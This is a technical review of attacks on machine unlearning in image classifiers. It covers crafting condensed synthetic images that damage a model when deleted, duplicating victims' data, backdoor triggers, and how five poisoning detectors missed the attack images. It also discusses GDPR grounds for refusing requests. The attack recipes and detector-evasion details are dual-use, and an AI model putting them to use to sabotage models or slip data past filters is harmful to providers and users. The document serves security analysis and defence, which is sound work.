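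Neither method limits which genuine records a user can ask the provider to remove. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random selections of CIFAR-10 training images for each of several set sizes and unlearned each one by gradient ascent. Unlearning an ordinary selection of ten images left the model with an error rate of 3.8% on the retained data, but the most harmful selection raised it to 30.9%. To exploit this, an attacker would need the right to delete more than ten images and a way to test many selections of them, such as a private copy of the model.

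### What a perfect match leaves open

An exact hash match establishes that the training data contained a file with the same bits, but not who supplied it. Anyone with a copy of a public photograph can compute its hash, so knowing the hash does not prove ownership. A provider can check ownership only if it recorded which account contributed each record, and a dataset collected from the web may have no such accounts.

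A hash match also doesn't show how someone made the record or what will happen when the provider removes it. The synthetic images in Ma and colleagues' attack match their stored hashes because the user doesn't change them between training and the deletion request.

The training data may also contain other copies of the record. *Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who copies a victim's records and adds the copies to the training data, for instance by uploading them to a public repository. After training, the attacker asks the model's owner to unlearn the copies. The owner complies, but the victim's originals remain, so the model still behaves as though the copies had not been removed. The attacker then accuses the owner of ignoring the request.

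To test whether the copies still influenced the model, Ye and colleagues added the same backdoor trigger to the victim's CIFAR-10 images and the attacker's copies, so that the model assigned any image with the trigger to a chosen class. They then removed the copies and retrained the model from scratch. The trigger still worked on 99.6% of the deleted images according to their text, or 99.96% according to their table.

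The retraining met the definition of exact unlearning, although they present this as a failure of retraining. The new model learned only from the retain set, which happened to contain the same pictures. The compliance test was at fault, because it can't distinguish the influence of a deleted copy from that of a remaining original. This matters to a provider that has to prove it granted a request, and it can happen without an attacker if two honest people contribute the same photograph.

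The evidence from ordinary accuracy is weaker. After retraining without 600 CIFAR-10 images, the model classified 72.2% of them correctly, compared with 67.8% of unseen test images. Ye and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the duplicates left in the training data, but 4.4 percentage points is only a little more than twice the sampling error for 600 images. When they removed 2,000 images, the gap disappeared, with 67.8% accuracy on the deleted images and 68.0% on the test set. The 600 deleted images seem to have been near-duplicates of the victim's images, since the model scored 86.5% on the victim's originals and would have scored the same on identical copies.

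### Copies that escape duplicate checks

An owner could look for duplicates before training or before granting a request. Exact copies are easy to find with a cryptographic hash, so Ye and colleagues designed copies that look different to people but similar to a neural network. They train a second network to redraw each victim image x as a new image x′ that makes the following sum small:

‖E(x′) − E(x)‖₁ − λ ‖x′ − x‖₁

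E is a publicly available image classifier with its last layers removed, so E(x) describes the picture's features, such as shapes and textures. The subscript 1 means the sum of the absolute differences. The first term keeps the features similar, the second rewards large changes to the pixels, and the constant λ sets the balance between them.

Huang and colleagues' attacker wants altered images to pass as the originals, while this attacker wants copies to pass as different images. A loose threshold helps the first attacker and a strict one helps the second, so if a provider uses one distance measure against both attacks, adjusting the threshold to hinder one attacker helps the other.

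Ye and colleagues tested a duplicate check that compared features extracted by another trained network, but it caught only about half of the redrawn images. They then had the owner unlearn the requested data and the originals of any detected duplicates. After retraining, accuracy was 75.9% on the deleted images and 68.8% on the test set, because about half of the originals remained. When they assumed perfect detection, the figures were 69.5% and 67.7%, so the attacker could no longer point to a clear difference.

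This remedy removes the victim's data without the victim's consent. An attacker could copy someone else's records and request deletion of the copies, and the model owner would then remove the originals as a precaution. Ye and colleagues observed a similar effect in experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error in simulated environments. When the owner unlearned both the attacker's environment and the victim's original, two of the three unlearning methods made the program perform worse in the victim's environment, as the attacker had intended.

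In some of Ye and colleagues' experiments, the requests also sharply reduced the model's accuracy. Unlearning the copied images by random relabelling, for example, lowered CIFAR-10 test accuracy from 68.6% to 11.8%. They do not compare this with an ordinary request of the same size, so it is unclear how much the duplication contributed. The damage was largely repairable in a related test, where relabelling followed by further training on the retained data left test accuracy at 65.6%, compared with 69.1% before the request.

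The same problem arises in federated learning, where participants train on their own data and send parameter updates to a server, which combines them into a shared model. Ye and colleagues describe an attacker who returns the shared model itself as a contribution in every round, then asks the server to unlearn everything the attacker sent. The request matches the server's log exactly, but the contributions contain what the model learned from the other participants.

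On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, unlearning these contributions by gradient ascent reduced test accuracy from 98.2% to 18.5%. Accuracy stayed at 98.1% when the server detected exact copies and refused the request. When the attacker sent models with different parameters but similar outputs, accuracy fell to 43.1% despite this check. Retraining without the attacker's contributions kept accuracy at 97.8%, although repeating training with every participant would often be impractical.

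### When the law allows a refusal

If the GDPR applies, a provider that suspects an attack still needs a legal basis for refusing the request. The right to erasure covers only the requester's personal data, so the law might not oblige a provider to remove a synthetic picture of an airplane. A provider would still be vulnerable if it promised to delete anything its users contribute, or if it could not tell synthetic records from personal ones.

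Article 12 of the GDPR contains rules on identity and abuse. Paragraph 6 lets a controller with reasonable doubts about a requester's identity ask for more information to confirm it. This can stop someone from deleting a stranger's photograph, but it doesn't stop an attacker who uses their own name and asks to delete records they contributed.

Paragraph 5 applies to requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", in particular because they are repetitive. The controller may charge a reasonable fee or refuse to act, but must prove that the request fits this description. It was long uncertain whether a single, formally valid request could qualify.

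The Court of Justice of the EU addressed this in March 2026, in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC*. A man living in Austria subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and asked 13 days later to see the data it held about him. The optician refused, alleging that the man routinely signed up for newsletters to make such requests and then claim compensation. The man demanded at least €1,000. The Court held that even a first request can be excessive if the controller shows that the person made it with an abusive intention, such as artificially creating the conditions for gaining an advantage from the GDPR.

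The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), lists circumstances that a controller should consider, including whether the person had to provide the data, why they provided it, how soon the request followed, and how they behaved. Several of these would fit a user who volunteers records intending to withdraw them later. The judgment concerns access requests and does not decide how the test applies to erasure, but paragraph 5 covers both kinds of request, so a court could plausibly apply similar reasoning to a malicious deletion request.

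The number of requests a person sends is unlikely to be enough to show abuse. *A summary of 2025's key CJEU data protection judgments*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes an earlier case about a person who had sent many complaints to a data protection authority. The CJEU required evidence of abusive intent and warned that counting complaints could arbitrarily restrict people's rights.

EU lawmakers are considering changes to these rules. The European Commission's original proposal would have expressly allowed controllers to refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection. It would also have lowered the burden of proof, because a controller can't easily know what a requester intends. In *Court of Justice of the European Union rules that a first data subject access request can be refused as excessive*, the law firm Faegre Drinker sees a tension between this proposal and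 the Court's stricter demand for evidence.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, says a request could count as excessive if the controller demonstrates "an abusive intention". One example is a series of identical or very similar requests submitted solely to harm the controller. This wording comes closer to sabotage than the facts of the optician's case, although the summary again mentions access requests and not erasure. The amendment was not yet law in late October. Negotiations with the European Parliament had to wait until its members agreed their position, as The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

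Under either the current Article 12 or the Council's text, a provider that could prove bad faith would therefore have an arguable basis for refusing an otherwise valid request. A matching hash does not help prove intent. The GDPR normally gives a controller a month to respond, so a provider could first unlearn the records on a private copy of the model and measure the damage. But a large fall in accuracy would not prove malice, since a random selection of records raised the error to 30.9% in Huang and colleagues' test. The exceptions to the right to erasure do not mention a model's accuracy, although one protects scientific research that erasure would seriously impair.

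## The 2024 attack with helpful training data

Ma and colleagues released the "unlearning usability attack" as a preprint in July 2024. It passes a hash check because the attacker asks the provider to delete exactly the files they contributed before training. In the main CIFAR-10 test, the attacker supplied 100 images, or 0.2% of the training data. Unlearning them left the model about 20 to 76 percentage points less accurate than unlearning 100 ordinary images did, depending on the provider's unlearning method.

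### Preparing the request before training

The attacker contributes images to the company that trains the model, and goes through four steps:

1. Collect images that resemble the training data, and compute from them a few synthetic images for each class.
2. Contribute the synthetic images with the right labels, so that their hashes enter the company's table.
3. Wait while the company trains the model and puts it to use.
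4. Send the same files back with a deletion request. The hashes match, and the provider unlearns the images.

The attacker finishes all the computation before the model exists, and needs no queries, no access to the parameters, and no knowledge of which network or unlearning method the provider will use. But the attacker has to contribute data early, guess what the training data will look like, and hope that the provider doesn't discard the contribution. The last condition may be easy to meet, since the poisoning detectors that Ma and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 flagged none of the images.

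Ma and colleagues count it as over-unlearning whenever the model is less accurate after the attacker's request than after an ordinary one. Any such gap counts, even one that could be due to chance, so the size of the gap matters more than whether there is one.

### Condensing a dataset into a few images

Ma and colleagues call the attacker's images informative benign data and make them by dataset condensation, which replaces a large training set with a much smaller synthetic one. Researchers developed condensation to save computation, for example when comparing thousands of network designs that must each be trained on the same data. Training on 500 images takes far less time than training on 50,000.

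A simpler way to shrink a dataset is to pick representative real images. Zhao and Bilen (2021) object in *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching* that the result can never contain more information than the chosen images. A synthetic image avoids this limit because its pixels can combine features of many real ones.

Let T be the large real dataset and M the small synthetic one. Let θ_T and θ_M be the parameters of two networks of the same design, one trained on each dataset. The aim of condensation is that

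E[ℓ(z, θ_M)] ≈ E[ℓ(z, θ_T)]

where E stands for the average over new records z from the same source as T. In words, the network trained on the synthetic images should do about as well on unseen images as the network trained on the real ones.

The direct way to find M is to train a network on the current synthetic images, measure its loss on the real ones, adjust the pixels to reduce that loss, and repeat, which means training a network for every adjustment. One of the faster methods of this kind took 15 hours on a graphics processor to make 500 CIFAR-10 images, about as long as training six networks on the full dataset. *Improved Distribution Matching for Dataset Condensation* (2023) also describes the older methods as scaling poorly to large datasets. Zhao and Bilen's method, distribution matching, was about 45 times as fast, reducing 15 hours to 20 minutes. At that speed, an attacker with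 one graphics card could run condensation.

### Matching average features

Distribution matching avoids the inner training by comparing the two sets of images directly. It passes them through a neural network that turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers shorter than the list of pixel values, and moves the average embedding of the synthetic images towards that of the real ones. The search looks for the set M that minimises

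E_{ω,a} ‖ (1/|T|) Σᵢ φ_ω(a(xᵢ)) − (1/|M|) Σⱼ φ_ω(a(mⱼ)) ‖²

The terms have these meanings:

- xᵢ is a real image and mⱼ a synthetic one. |T| and |M| are the numbers of images in the two sets.
- φ_ω is a network with randomly drawn parameters ω. It computes the embedding.
- a is a random change such as a crop or a rotation. The program makes the same change to the real and the synthetic images, so that the synthetic ones remain useful to networks trained on altered pictures.
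- Each sum, divided by the number of images, is a mean embedding. The double bars and the square give the squared distance between the two means.
- E_{ω,a} is the average over many random networks and many random changes.

The program compares images only within a class, so when it processes airplanes, T and M contain only airplanes. Each synthetic image keeps its class label throughout, so the attacker can contribute it with a correct label.

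In Zhao and Bilen's experiments, the program started with randomly chosen real images and turned them into synthetic ones over 20,000 rounds for MNIST and the CIFAR datasets. In each round, it drew a new random network, which was never trained, and took a batch of real images from every class. It computed the squared distance between the real and synthetic means for each class and added up the distances. It then calculated how this total depended on each pixel of the synthetic images and adjusted the pixels slightly to lower it.

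A small example shows why the method uses many networks. Suppose a class has four images, each a single pixel, with values 0, 0, 4 and 4. The first network returns the value unchanged, so the mean embedding is 2, and one synthetic image of value 2 matches it. The second network subtracts 2 from the value and replaces any negative result with 0. The real images now give 0, 0, 2 and 2, with a mean of 1, but the synthetic image gives 0. The best single image for both networks has the value 2.5 and matches neither mean exactly, whereas two synthetic images with values 0 and 4 match both. Because each network captures a different aspect of the data, a synthetic set that matches the real mean on many networks has to reproduce the variety within the class as well as its average.

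Zhao and Bilen give two reasons from earlier research why untrained networks can work for this. Random networks have produced useful features in several vision tasks, and they tend to preserve distances, so images of the same class stay closer together than images of different classes. In Zhao and Bilen's own tests, random networks did at least as well as trained ones. An attacker therefore doesn't need any trained model, let alone a copy of the target.

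*M3D* (2023) points out a weakness in the formula and proposes a refinement. The formula aligns only the mean of the features and ignores other properties of their distribution, such as their spread. *InkDrop* (2026), a paper on backdoor attacks against condensed datasets, still treats distribution matching as a prominent approach and describes improved versions, with stronger image alterations and with feature networks that change during the search. Ma and colleagues used the basic version, so an attacker today could start from better condensed images, although images that train a model better would not necessarily do more damage when the provider unlearns them.

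Zhao and Bilen also derive a link between features and gradients that bears on deletion. In the last layer of a classifier, the gradient for the weights of class k on a single image is

(p_k − y_k) h

Here h is the list of features that enters the layer, p_k is the probability that the network assigns to class k, and y_k is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise. The average gradient over a batch of images from one class is thus a weighted mean of their features, with the largest weights on the images that the network gets most wrong. Ten images with the same mean features as the 5,000 airplanes in CIFAR-10 could therefore produce a last-layer gradient in roughly the same direction as all 5,000, if the match carries over from random networks to the trained one and the network's errors are similar across the images. With gradient-based unlearning, a request to forget the ten images would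 then resemble a request to forget the whole class.

### How much the synthetic images teach

To check that condensation worked, Ma and colleagues trained small networks on only one image per class, either a condensed image or a randomly chosen real one. The figures are test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | One real image per class | One condensed image per class |
|---|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 48.9 | 85.7 |
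| Fashion-MNIST | 52.5 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0 | 28.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.4 | 12.0 |

Fashion-MNIST contains small grayscale images of clothing in ten classes. The 4.4% for real CIFAR-100 images is close to the 4.2% that Zhao and Bilen report for random selection.

The condensed images teach a network more than the same number of real ones. On MNIST, a network trained on ten condensed images can recognise most digits. But on CIFAR-10, a network trained on ten condensed images is right only 28% of the time, compared with about 90% for one trained on the full dataset. The condensed images are therefore "informative" only relative to the same number of ordinary images.

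The images are "helpful" when a network has little else to learn from, but adding 100 of them to a full training set left accuracy about the same.

### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs real images to condense. Ma and colleagues consider three situations that differ in how much of the training data the attacker can see.

| Attacker's position | Data available for condensation | Datasets attacked |
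|---|---|---|
| Colludes with the developer | All the training data | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 |
| Colludes with other contributors | 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data (2%, 5% or 10% for CIFAR) | The same four |
| Acts alone | A different but related dataset | MNIST-M, Tiny-ImageNet |

Colluding with the developer gives the attacker the most information but is probably the hardest to arrange. An insider could pass on the dataset, though someone with that much access might have simpler ways to sabotage a model. It is easier to imagine a group of contributors pooling their own images for one member to condense. On CIFAR-10, 2% of the training set is 1,000 images, or 100 per class, which the attacker condenses to 10 per class. On CIFAR-100, the same share is only 10 images per class, which the attacker condenses to one.

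The attacker who acts alone has not seen any of the other contributors' data and uses a public dataset with some of the same classes. Ma and colleagues treat this case as a lower bound on what the attack can do.

### How the tests worked

The main tests targeted a ResNet-18, while the attacker made the images with a simpler network of three convolutional blocks. The attacker contributed 10 synthetic images per class for most datasets and one per class for CIFAR-100, which again totaled 100 images.

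After training, Ma and colleagues had the model unlearn either the synthetic images or the same share of ordinary ones. They tried amnesiac unlearning, gradient ascent, and Warnecke and colleagues' first-order and second-order updates. The altered copies used in the last two methods were the same images with a perturbation added and the label unchanged. The provider could not repair the model with retained data under any of the methods.

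They first tuned each method on ordinary images to find the settings that unlearned most thoroughly without much loss of accuracy. They then used the same settings, and the same number of passes, on the synthetic images. Ordinary deletions look almost harmless partly because the researchers would have rejected any settings that made them harmful. They did not tune the settings for the synthetic images, which might have needed a smaller step size.

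The procedure reasonably represents an automated service, which would probably fix its settings in advance and apply them to every request. It represents less well a provider that tests the model after each request and can retry with a smaller step. The accuracy figures also don't show whether the model forgot both sets of images equally well, so some of the damage could come from changing the model more than was needed to forget the synthetic images.

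### Results with all the training data

The CIFAR-10 model had a test accuracy of 89.52% before any deletion. The table shows its accuracy afterwards, in per cent, and the difference in percentage points.

| Unlearning method | After ordinary deletion | After the attack | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Amnesiac | 86.01 | 10.25 | 75.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 89.39 | 69.79 | 19.60 |
| First-order | 89.30 | 67.36 | 21.94 |
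| Second-order | 89.58 | 57.51 | 32.07 |

Amnesiac unlearning reduced the model's accuracy to the level of random guessing, which is 10% for ten classes. The other three methods left a working classifier that made between three and four times as many errors as before. With these methods, accuracy on the training data also fell, from 97.13% to between 61% and 76%. The model therefore misclassified images that it had learned and that nobody had asked it to forget.

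The attack also worked on the other three datasets. The figures below are test accuracy after the attack, in per cent.

| Dataset | Before any deletion | Amnesiac | Gradient ascent | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 99.06 | 44.33 | 76.10 | 60.18 | 51.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.56 | 43.47 | 49.53 | 64.88 | 62.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.38 | 3.17 | 41.76 | 35.62 | 42.86 |

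None of the three methods that use gradients at the trained parameters was consistently the safest. Gradient ascent lost the least accuracy on MNIST but the most on Fashion-MNIST. A provider could not protect itself just by choosing among these methods.

The amnesiac results need the most caution. Amnesiac unlearning of even 100 ordinary CIFAR-100 images reduced accuracy from 64.38% to 47.38%, while the other three methods reduced it by less than 1.5 points on the same task. Amnesiac unlearning has no step size to adjust, and the experiment did not allow the further training that Graves and colleagues expected a model to need after many subtractions. A provider would be unlikely to run the method in this form if a routine request reduced accuracy by 17 points.

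Ma and colleagues also departed from normal practice in their analysis of amnesiac unlearning by keeping the synthetic and ordinary images in separate batches, so that they could record the effect of each kind. If a service shuffles its data, 100 images will usually be scattered over nearly 100 batches in each epoch. The service would then have to subtract the updates from all those batches, instead of from the four or so that would hold the images if they were kept together in batches of 32. An ordinary deletion would therefore do much more damage, and the difference between its effect and the attack's could shrink.

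According to the paper's abstract, the attack reduces accuracy by "up to 50%". The largest difference in the detailed results is 76.63 points, for amnesiac unlearning on CIFAR-10. Excluding amnesiac unlearning, the largest is 47.34 points, for the second-order update on MNIST, which is close to the abstract's figure. The lower figure is also the better guide to the attack's danger, because amnesiac unlearning can greatly reduce accuracy even without an attack.

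A cautious provider might repeat the unlearning several times to make sure that no trace of the data remains. This protects an honest requester's privacy but makes this attack worse. Ma and colleagues found that repeated rounds usually reduced accuracy by less than 10% when the images were ordinary and by more than 40% when they were synthetic.

All these tests compare the synthetic images with ordinary users' images, so they don't show whether an attacker needs synthetic images. Herding, one of the selection methods that Zhao and Bilen used for comparison, picks real images whose average is close to that of the whole dataset. A forget set chosen this way would be a harder comparison than a random one. Huang and colleagues' search through random selections of real images suggests that the choice of real images matters.

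### Results with part of the training data

The attack on CIFAR-10 became weaker under three of the four methods when there was less data to condense. The table shows how many points lower the accuracy was after the attack than after an ordinary deletion.

| Share of training data known | Amnesiac | Gradient ascent | First-order | Second-order |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 76.63 | 11.43 | 14.13 | 12.32 |
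| 5% | 74.12 | 14.04 | 19.43 | 17.00 |
| 10% | 75.97 | 17.89 | 20.63 | 25.17 |
| 100% | 75.76 | 19.60 | 21.94 | 32.07 |

Against gradient ascent and the first-order update, a tenth of the data was almost as useful to the attacker as all of it. Even 1,000 images were enough to lower the model's accuracy by more than 11 points. The smallest drop on any of the four datasets was also about 11 points, for the first-order update on CIFAR-100 when the attacker knew 2% of the data. The CIFAR-10 models were between 89.5% and 90.2% accurate before the deletions, so a developer watching this figure would have had no warning.

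Knowing more of the data did not always make the attack stronger. On Fashion-MNIST, the second-order update lost 22.19 points when the attacker knew 1% of the data, 14.11 at 5% and 28.02 at 10%. There is only one result for each setting, so it is unclear how much of this is variation between runs. Most of the differences between the attack and an ordinary deletion are too large to be explained by such variation, but the exact ranking of methods and knowledge levels is uncertain.

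### Results with a different dataset

Ma and colleagues tested the attacker who acts alone on two targets. For MNIST-M, which consists of handwritten digits laid over natural scenes, the attacker condensed plain MNIST digits. For Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 categories, the attacker condensed CIFAR-10 images, and Ma and colleagues used only categories that the two datasets share, such as cats, dogs and cars. The table again gives the extra loss compared with an ordinary deletion, in percentage points.

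| Target | Synthetic share of training data | Amnesiac | Gradient ascent | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST-M | 0.33% | 11.62 | 23.68 | 24.89 | 28.89 |
| MNIST-M | 0.50% | 39.15 | 37.76 | 29.88 | 33.33 |
| MNIST-M | 0.66% | 37.32 | 46.97 | 36.66 | 42.23 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1% | 22.00 | 6.00 | 5.33 | 10.67 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 2% | 16.00 | 7.33 | 7.00 | 7.33 |

The attack on MNIST-M was very effective, but the attacker knew more than the phrase "a different dataset" implies, because MNIST-M is a variant of MNIST with the same kind of digits on busier backgrounds. Few commercial datasets have such a similar public counterpart. A person checking the contributions might also notice the condensed digits, because they are plain grey and the others are coloured.

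Tiny-ImageNet is the more realistic test, and the attack was much weaker there even though the attacker supplied a larger share of the data. Except with amnesiac unlearning, the extra loss was between 5 and 11 points. These figures are imprecise. Every test accuracy for Tiny-ImageNet is a multiple of one third of a percentage point, which is consistent with a test set of 300 images. If so, a loss of 5.33 points amounts to 16 images. Before any deletion, the models' accuracy was 77.67% in the 1% experiment and 74.33% in the 2% experiment, so two models trained on nearly the same data already differed by more than 3 points.

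All eight comparisons went against the synthetic images, so the effect on Tiny-ImageNet is likely real. But an outsider without a sample of the training data, or of something very close to it, could expect to do only modest damage to a model if the provider uses gradient-based unlearning.

### Other networks and larger contributions

Ma and colleagues also varied the network that the attacker uses to make the images. They condensed CIFAR-10 separately with the simple convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and AlexNet (an older image-recognition design), then tested each set of images against all three kinds of model. The synthetic images again made up 0.2% of the training data. The ranges below cover all nine combinations.

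| Unlearning method | Smallest loss of accuracy (points) | Largest loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Amnesiac | 65.4 | 72.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 31.4 | 40.8 |
| First-order | 22.0 | 28.1 |
| Second-order | 29.7 | 35.9 |

The choice of network made little difference, so an attacker does not have to guess which one the company will train. Images from the simple convolutional network were usually the most harmful. Ma and colleagues think these images contain more information.

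One of these results conflicts with the main experiment, where the ResNet-18 lost about 20 points on CIFAR-10 after gradient ascent with the same share of synthetic images. In the transfer tests, gradient ascent always caused a loss of at least 31 points. Different unlearning settings or variation between training runs could explain the gap. Either way, the size of the loss is not stable, and a provider could see one considerably larger than 20 points.

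Deleting a larger set of synthetic images also did more damage, whether the attacker knew all the training data or only 1% or 2% of it. Before deletion, adding more of these images had almost no effect on the model's accuracy and occasionally raised it slightly, as long as they stayed below 1% of the training data.

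## Why poisoning detectors accepted the data

A developer who accepts data from strangers may filter it before training, so Ma and colleagues tried five poisoning detectors on CIFAR-10 data that contained the synthetic images. According to their tables, none of the detectors flagged any of these images.

All five detectors look for backdoors. In a typical backdoor attack, someone adds a trigger, such as a small coloured square, to pictures of trucks and labels them "deer". Ma and colleagues ran the detectors on three backdoor attacks for comparison. BadNets stamps a small pattern on each image, Blend mixes a pattern into the picture, and both change the label. The third, a label-consistent attack, uses labels that look right to a person.

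### Looking for traces in a trained model

Four of the detectors are passive, meaning the developer trains a model on the suspect data in the usual way, then examines how the model responds to each image.

The oldest is Spectral Signatures, which Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) introduced in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. It takes one class at a time and describes each image by its features h_i, the numbers that one of the network's later layers computes. If h̄ is the mean of the class and v is the direction in which the features vary most, the image's outlier score is

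s_i = [(h_i − h̄) · v]²

A trigger is a strong clue to the label, so the network learns to respond strongly to it, and the images that carry it end up far from the others in one direction. The developer removes the images with the highest scores and retrains. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the developer expects, so the method discards some images from every class even when the data is clean. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code.

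Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate clean from poisoned images if the squared distance between the means of the two groups is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction and ε is the poisoned share of the class. The guarantee requires the means to be about 8σ apart if 10% of the class is poisoned, and about 24σ apart if 1% is.

Small groups of poisoned images are a problem in practice too. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that Spectral Signatures failed on CIFAR-10 when an attack with a one-pixel trigger used between 64 and 256 poisoned images. The features often vary most in a direction unrelated to the trigger. Suppose a class has two features, with standard deviations of 10 and 1 among clean images, and a trigger shifts the second feature by 5 in one image out of 20. Spectral Signatures scores images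 along the first feature, where they vary most, and misses the shift.

SPECTRE first estimates the mean and spread of the clean images, using statistics that a few outliers barely affect. It then rescales the features so that clean images vary equally in all directions, which is called whitening. After this step, both features in the example have a standard deviation of 1, and the images with the trigger stand out because they are shifted by 5. SPECTRE scores each image by its distance from the centre, giving more weight to directions in which the whole class varies more than clean images should.

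STRIP, which Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe in *STRIP*, tests an image by blending it with, for example, 100 others. If a handwritten 8 is mixed with other digits, the model's predictions vary from blend to blend. But if the 8 carries a trigger for the class "7", the model confidently predicts 7 almost every time. STRIP calculates the entropy of each prediction,

H = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

where p_k is the probability that the model assigns to class k, and averages it over the blends. The entropy is 0 when the model is certain and rises as it spreads the probability over more classes. In one CIFAR-10 test, clean images had an average entropy of 0.97, while no image with the trigger exceeded 0.00000001. The developer chooses a cut-off that rejects a small share of clean images, such as 1%, and flags everything below it.

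SCAn, from *Demon in the Variant* by Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), looks for two groups of images inside one class. It splits an image's features into an identity, which all images of a class share, and a variation caused by factors like pose and lighting. It assumes the variation follows the same distribution in every class, so it can estimate that distribution from the whole dataset. For each class, it tests whether two groups with different identities fit the features much better than one. If they do, some of the images probably came from another class.

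### Making the model forget what is normal

The fifth detector, confusion training (CT), is active, because the developer changes the training to expose the poisoned images. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, start with a model trained on the suspect data and set aside a small collection of clean images. They then continue training on both sets at once, with the loss

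[ℓ(suspect images, given labels) + (λ − 1) ℓ(clean images, wrong labels)] / λ

The wrong labels are random and change at every step, so the model cannot memorise them. They also carry more weight than the given labels, because λ is greater than 2. The model gradually loses the ability to recognise an ordinary airplane or deer. But none of the clean images contains the trigger, so the training does not weaken the link between the trigger and its label. At the end, the developer flags every suspect image whose given label the model still predicts.

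### The detection rates

The table shows the share of attack images that each detector flagged on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Detector | BadNets | Blend | Label-consistent | Informative benign data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spectral Signatures | 100 | 96.5 | 57.5 | 0 |
| SPECTRE | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 0 |
| STRIP | 100 | 89.2 | 99 | 0 |
| SCAn | 100 | 96.8 | 97.8 | 0 |
| CT | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

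On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, CT also flagged all the BadNets and Blend images but none of the synthetic ones. According to the accompanying text, however, only "most" of the synthetic images escaped active detection. Perhaps a few detections were rounded down to 0%, or the wording is loose. Either way, an attacker would keep nearly all the synthetic images in the training data.

Detection rates for backdoor attacks depend heavily on the settings. In Qi and colleagues' tests, Spectral Signatures caught 58.7% of label-consistent images, close to the 57.5% here, but with a standard deviation of 33.8 percentage points over three runs. STRIP caught 14.0% of their Blend images, compared with 89.2% here.

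The synthetic images may also have been spread more thinly across classes than the backdoor images. Ma and colleagues used 500 attack images to test Spectral Signatures, five times as many as in their main attack. Backdoor images usually share one target label, so 500 of them would make up about 9% of one CIFAR-10 class. If the synthetic images were divided evenly among the ten classes, they would make up only 1% of each. All else being equal, this would make them harder to detect by examining one class at a time.

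### Why the synthetic images did not stand out

Three of the detectors accepted the synthetic images largely because the images have correct labels and no trigger. In STRIP, a synthetic airplane has normal entropy because it contains no pattern that dominates every blend. In CT, a model that no longer recognises airplanes should also misclassify the synthetic ones. SCAn finds no second identity in the class because the attacker made the synthetic airplanes from images of airplanes.

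Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE work only when the features of the attack images are far from those of the clean ones. Condensation brings the mean features of the two groups together on random networks, but the detectors use a trained one, so the match might not have carried over. Ma and colleagues plotted the trained network's features and found the synthetic images mixed in with clean images of the same class, while BadNets and Blend images were clearly separate.

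Ma and colleagues also describe the synthetic images as close to the centre of their class. Matching the means does not guarantee this, because two images on opposite sides of the centre can have the same average as two images at the centre. The detection rate of zero is better evidence. Spectral Signatures always flags some images, and in Qi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests it wrongly flagged at least 4.2% of the clean ones. At that rate, it would flag about 21 of 500 randomly chosen clean images. If Ma and colleagues used similar settings, the synthetic images must have had unusually low outlier scores, making them more typical of their classes than ordinary photographs are. Whitening would not expose such images, because an image at the centre of its class stays there after the features are rescaled.

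### What a rate of 0% shows

The detectors were designed to find backdoors, and the synthetic images contain none, so the detectors were correct to flag 0% of them. The same rate would be a failure against a backdoor attack. A developer relying on these detectors would still let the attacker's images through, which is all the attacker needs. However, the result does not show that the images would escape a detector designed to find them.

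A rate of 0% is not evidence that data is harmless, either. Qi and colleagues tested the same detectors on three backdoor attacks designed to make poisoned images resemble clean ones in the model's features. The first column below shows the percentage of images each detector flagged in a CIFAR-10 dataset with no poisoned images. The others show the percentage of poisoned images it caught.

| Detector | Clean dataset | TaCT | Adap-Patch | Adap-Blend |
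|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spectral Signatures | 15.0 | 25.3 | 1.1 | 51.6 |
| SPECTRE | 7.5 | 100 | 77.8 | 90.2 |
| STRIP | 10.3 | 50.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| SCAn | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CT | 2.2 | 100 | 96.0 | 96.2 |

SCAn missed every poisoned image in all three attacks, including TaCT, which Tang and colleagues had introduced in the same paper as SCAn. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a similar failure of Spectral Signatures. In most of its tests, none of the flagged images was poisoned, even though the developer knew which class was poisoned and could flag 135 images when only 100 were poisoned.

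Condensed images can carry backdoors too. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), the attacker builds a trigger into a condensed dataset. The detector SPECTRE found the poisoned images in some cases, but its accuracy was never above 50% on STL-10, and another detector, SCAn, could not reliably identify the affected class. A clean result from these two detectors therefore doesn't prove that condensed images contain no backdoor.

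Ma and colleagues report only the share of attack images that each detector caught, not the false positive rates, which are in the first column of the table. A detector could catch 100% of the attack images by flagging the entire dataset, so the catch rate alone doesn't show whether a filter is usable. At the rates in the table, Spectral Signatures would discard 7,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images even if none were poisoned, and CT would discard 1,100.

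### Checks that Ma and colleagues did not try

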